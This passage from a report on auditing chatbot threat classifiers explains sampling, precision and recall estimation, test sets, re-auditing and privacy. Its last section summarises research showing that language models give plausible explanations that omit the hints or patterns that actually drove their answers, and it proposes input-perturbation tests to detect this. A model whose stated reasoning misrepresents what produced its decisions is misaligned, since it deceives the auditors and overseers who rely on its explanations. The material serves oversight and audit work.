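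4. Label the sample blind. Sekwenz and colleagues propose that at least two people label each item and that a team of experts settle their disagreements, which are common even among lawyers. The labellers shouldn't know the classifier's score. They also shouldn't know what the user did afterwards, because the legal question is what the evidence indicated at the time. They do need the surrounding messages, since "yes, let's do that" is harmless until one reads the antisemitic post above it.
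5. Compare the labels with the classifier's decisions, and calculate precision and recall with a margin of error for each.

Estimating precision requires little reading because every flagged conversation counts toward the estimate. If people read 400 randomly chosen flagged conversations and find that 320 are real threats, the estimated precision is 80%, give or take four percentage points.

### Why recall is hard to measure

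To estimate recall, an auditor has to find real threats independently of the classifier, and when threats are rare, nearly everything the auditor reads is harmless. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a threat, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about ten on average, but by chance it could easily contain anywhere from 4 to 17.

Suppose an audit sample contains exactly ten threats and the classifier flagged nine of them. The estimated recall is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 98%. The same audit therefore supports both an operator who advertises the 90% estimate and a critic who points out that the classifier may be missing two threats in five.

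Narrowing the interval to about five points either side would require about 140 real threats, which means sampling about 140,000 random conversations. At the 204 seconds per conversation assumed earlier for human review, one reader would need about four years of full-time work to label them, and double labelling would take eight.

Labelling mistakes make this worse. If labellers wrongly mark one harmless conversation in 1,000 as a threat, the sample of 10,000 will contain about 20 conversations labelled as threats, half of them mistakes. A classifier that caught nine of the ten real threats and correctly ignored the ten mislabelled conversations would appear to have a recall of 45% instead of 90%. At least one more person should therefore check every positive label, even if there isn't enough money to label everything twice.

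An operator might prefer to read only conversations that the classifier did not flag and report that it found no misses. If a share p of the unflagged conversations are real threats, the chance that a random sample of n contains none of them is

(1 − p)^n

The chance of finding no misses falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 3,000 conversations and no misses, p could still be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 missed threats per million conversations. The example has only 1,000 threats per million conversations in total, so this result barely rules out a classifier that catches nothing. A classifier that missed half the threats would pass the same test about 22% of the time.

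### Sampling by score

The auditor can do better by reading more conversations where misses are likely, as U.S. Bank's investigators did. The next table divides the million conversations into three bands by score and distributes the same 10,000 readings differently. The figures are invented, and a real auditor wouldn't know how many real threats each band contains.

| Score | Conversations | Real threats | Conversations read | Threats found | Estimated threats in the band (95% range) |
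|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 10,890 | 900 | 1,000 | 83 | 740 to 1,110 |
| Just below it | 20,000 | 80 | 5,000 | 20 | 50 to 120 |
| Far below it | 969,110 | 20 | 4,000 | 0 | 0 to 730 |

The auditor has to weight each threat found by the number of conversations it represents, which is about 11 in the top band, 4 in the middle band and 242 in the bottom band. The auditor would then estimate about 900 caught threats and 80 missed ones, for a recall of 92%, close to the true 90%. The auditor would also find 20 missed threats, whereas a random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain only one on average. The operator can study those 20 to learn what kinds of threats its classifier misses.

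The estimate is weakest in the bottom row. The auditor found no threats in 4,000 conversations from that band but still can't exclude 730 in the whole band, which would bring recall down to about 53%. A single threat in the sample would have cut the recall estimate from 92% to 74%. Sampling by score measures errors near the threshold much better, but the lower limit on recall still depends on how many threats the bottom band could contain. Threats that the classifier scores far too low, such as a calmly described plan or a threat in unfamiliar slang, would fall there.

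Reports from outside the classifier can help estimate how many cases it misses. Suppose that users, relatives and the police report 50 real threats in a year, and the classifier had flagged 45 of them. Its estimated recall is then 90%, with an interval of about 79% to 96%, and the estimate requires very little reading. Adam's Law requires operators to let third parties report child safety incidents, and the attorney general must set up a public complaints channel by 2028, so such reports should be available. But reported cases are likely to be more blatant and so easier for the classifier to find, which will tend to make the estimate too high. They also exclude cases like the rifle message, which only the operator can report because no other person has read it.

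### Test sets

A test set is a fixed collection of examples with agreed labels. An auditor can include 1,000 threats, enough to estimate recall to within about two percentage points, without reading a million conversations to find them. A test set is also the best way to check whether a classifier uses each element of a legal definition. Labellers can write two versions of the leftovers message, one with a joking reply from the brother and one with a frightened reply, and check whether the classifier's answer changes.

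The two-point margin applies only to the examples in the test set. If people invented the threats, the result measures how well the classifier detects invented threats, and real ones may be vaguer or stranger. Invented examples are sometimes unavoidable, as they were when Zufall's team tested prosecutors. Very few organisations can hold a test set of child abuse images, because possession itself is a crime.

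A false positive rate measured on a test set can also hold for live traffic if the harmless examples resemble real traffic, but test-set precision does not. The auditor can use the false positive rate to calculate precision at the real base rate.

A test set also becomes less reliable once the company has the examples, because the company can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and raise its score without getting better at classifying new messages. The auditor should keep most of the set secret, run it on the company's system without leaving a copy, and replace part of it each time. This requires being able to run the classifier, which European auditors can do but Adam's Law does not guarantee.

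### Changes between audits

An outcome audit covers one version of one system. If the operator later replaces the model, rewrites the prompt or raises the threshold, the measured recall no longer describes the system in use.

Adam's Law requires an extra audit before a "substantial modification", meaning one that materially changes the chatbot's functionality or performance, but only if the operator's own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. An operator that raised its crisis threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 to save on moderators could conclude that the risk had not increased. The European regulation is better on this point because it requires auditors to take relevant changes during the audited period into account when they choose a sample. With annual audits, though, a bad update could still go unnoticed for most of a year.

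A new version can be checked with little labelling by running it alongside the old one on the same traffic for a while and having people label only the conversations on which the two versions disagree. Suppose they disagree on 3,000 of a million conversations. If labellers find 60 real threats that only the new version flagged and 20 that only the old version flagged, the new version catches 40 more, and the other 997,000 conversations need no labelling. This shows whether recall has gone up or down, but not its level, because threats that both versions miss stay hidden. A regulator could reasonably require this comparison for every change to the model, prompt or threshold, and a full audit every year or two.

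### Reading private conversations

Everything so far assumes that somebody is allowed to read the sample. A random sample of 10,000 chatbot conversations would include people's medical worries, marital problems and confessions, almost none of which have anything to do with threats. These users have given no reason for suspicion, so a random audit sample is harder to justify than the review of a flagged conversation. But an operator that never reads unflagged conversations can't know what its classifier misses.

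Several measures reduce the intrusion:

- Auditors can read on the operator's premises, without copying anything. Adam's Law allows operators to insist on this for privacy reasons.
- Software can replace names and places. The replacements have to be consistent, because a labeller can't recognise a fixation on Ellis if every mention of him is simply blank.
- Users can volunteer their conversations, though people planning an attack are unlikely to volunteer.
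- A second model can read the whole sample first, so that people read only what either model flags, plus a small random share of the rest. Threats that both models overlook will mostly remain hidden.

European auditors need a sample that represents the whole audited period, but old content disappears. Sekwenz and colleagues cite research on Twitter, where the data available to researchers shrank by about 2% a month over the first 18 months. Privacy law also encourages operators to delete private conversations. Adam's Law requires operators to keep audit documentation for as long as the chatbot is in use plus five years, but has a comparable rule only for conversations that indicate self-harm. An operator could encrypt and set aside a small random sample of conversations each week, give only the auditor access, and delete the sample after the audit. This would retain far less private text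 than keeping everything, and the operator could not pick the weeks in which it did well.

### A model's stated reasons

A language model can explain each decision in terms of the statute, but the explanation may not describe what produced the decision. An auditor who reads the explanations instead of doing much of this work may therefore misjudge whether the model applies the law.

Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' explanations reveal what influenced their answers in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models multiple-choice questions after worked examples in which the correct answer was always A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that hardly ever mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Anthropic put hints about the answer into questions for newer models that reason at length before answering.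 When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned it only about 25% of the time, and the figure for DeepSeek's R1 was 39%. Later models may disclose such influences more often, but an auditor can't assume so without testing the model in question.

A legal classifier might flag a post because of its dialect or rough tone, then justify the decision by calling the post incitement. The explanation might even be legally sound. An auditor who read only the explanations would approve the decision and not learn that the classifier allows the same post in standard English.

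A more reliable method is to change the input and see whether the decision changes. If a model's stated reason for flagging the rifle message is that the sender had mentioned practising, the auditor can delete that remark and run the conversation again. If the message is still flagged, the remark was not necessary to the decision. Adding a message in which Ellis lends the sender the rifle should lower the score, while rewriting the conversation in another dialect should not change it. An auditor can repeat such tests on hundreds of conversations and report how often the stated reason affected the decision.

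The system's design can also make part of the reasoning visible. A program determines the verdict solely from the model's answers to von Cossel's separate questions, so an auditor can find which element of the definition caused a wrong decision and measure errors for each element. The design does not show how the model reached an individual answer, such as "yes" on incitement.

A classifier's stated reasons may not faithfully record how it reached a decision, but they are still useful for judging that decision, because a person can look up the messages they cite. Appeal courts likewise review individual cases using judges' written reasons, which may not be faithful records either. But an auditor wants to predict how the classifier will treat the next million cases, and for that purpose a few hundred blind labels are stronger evidence than a thousand well-argued explanations.
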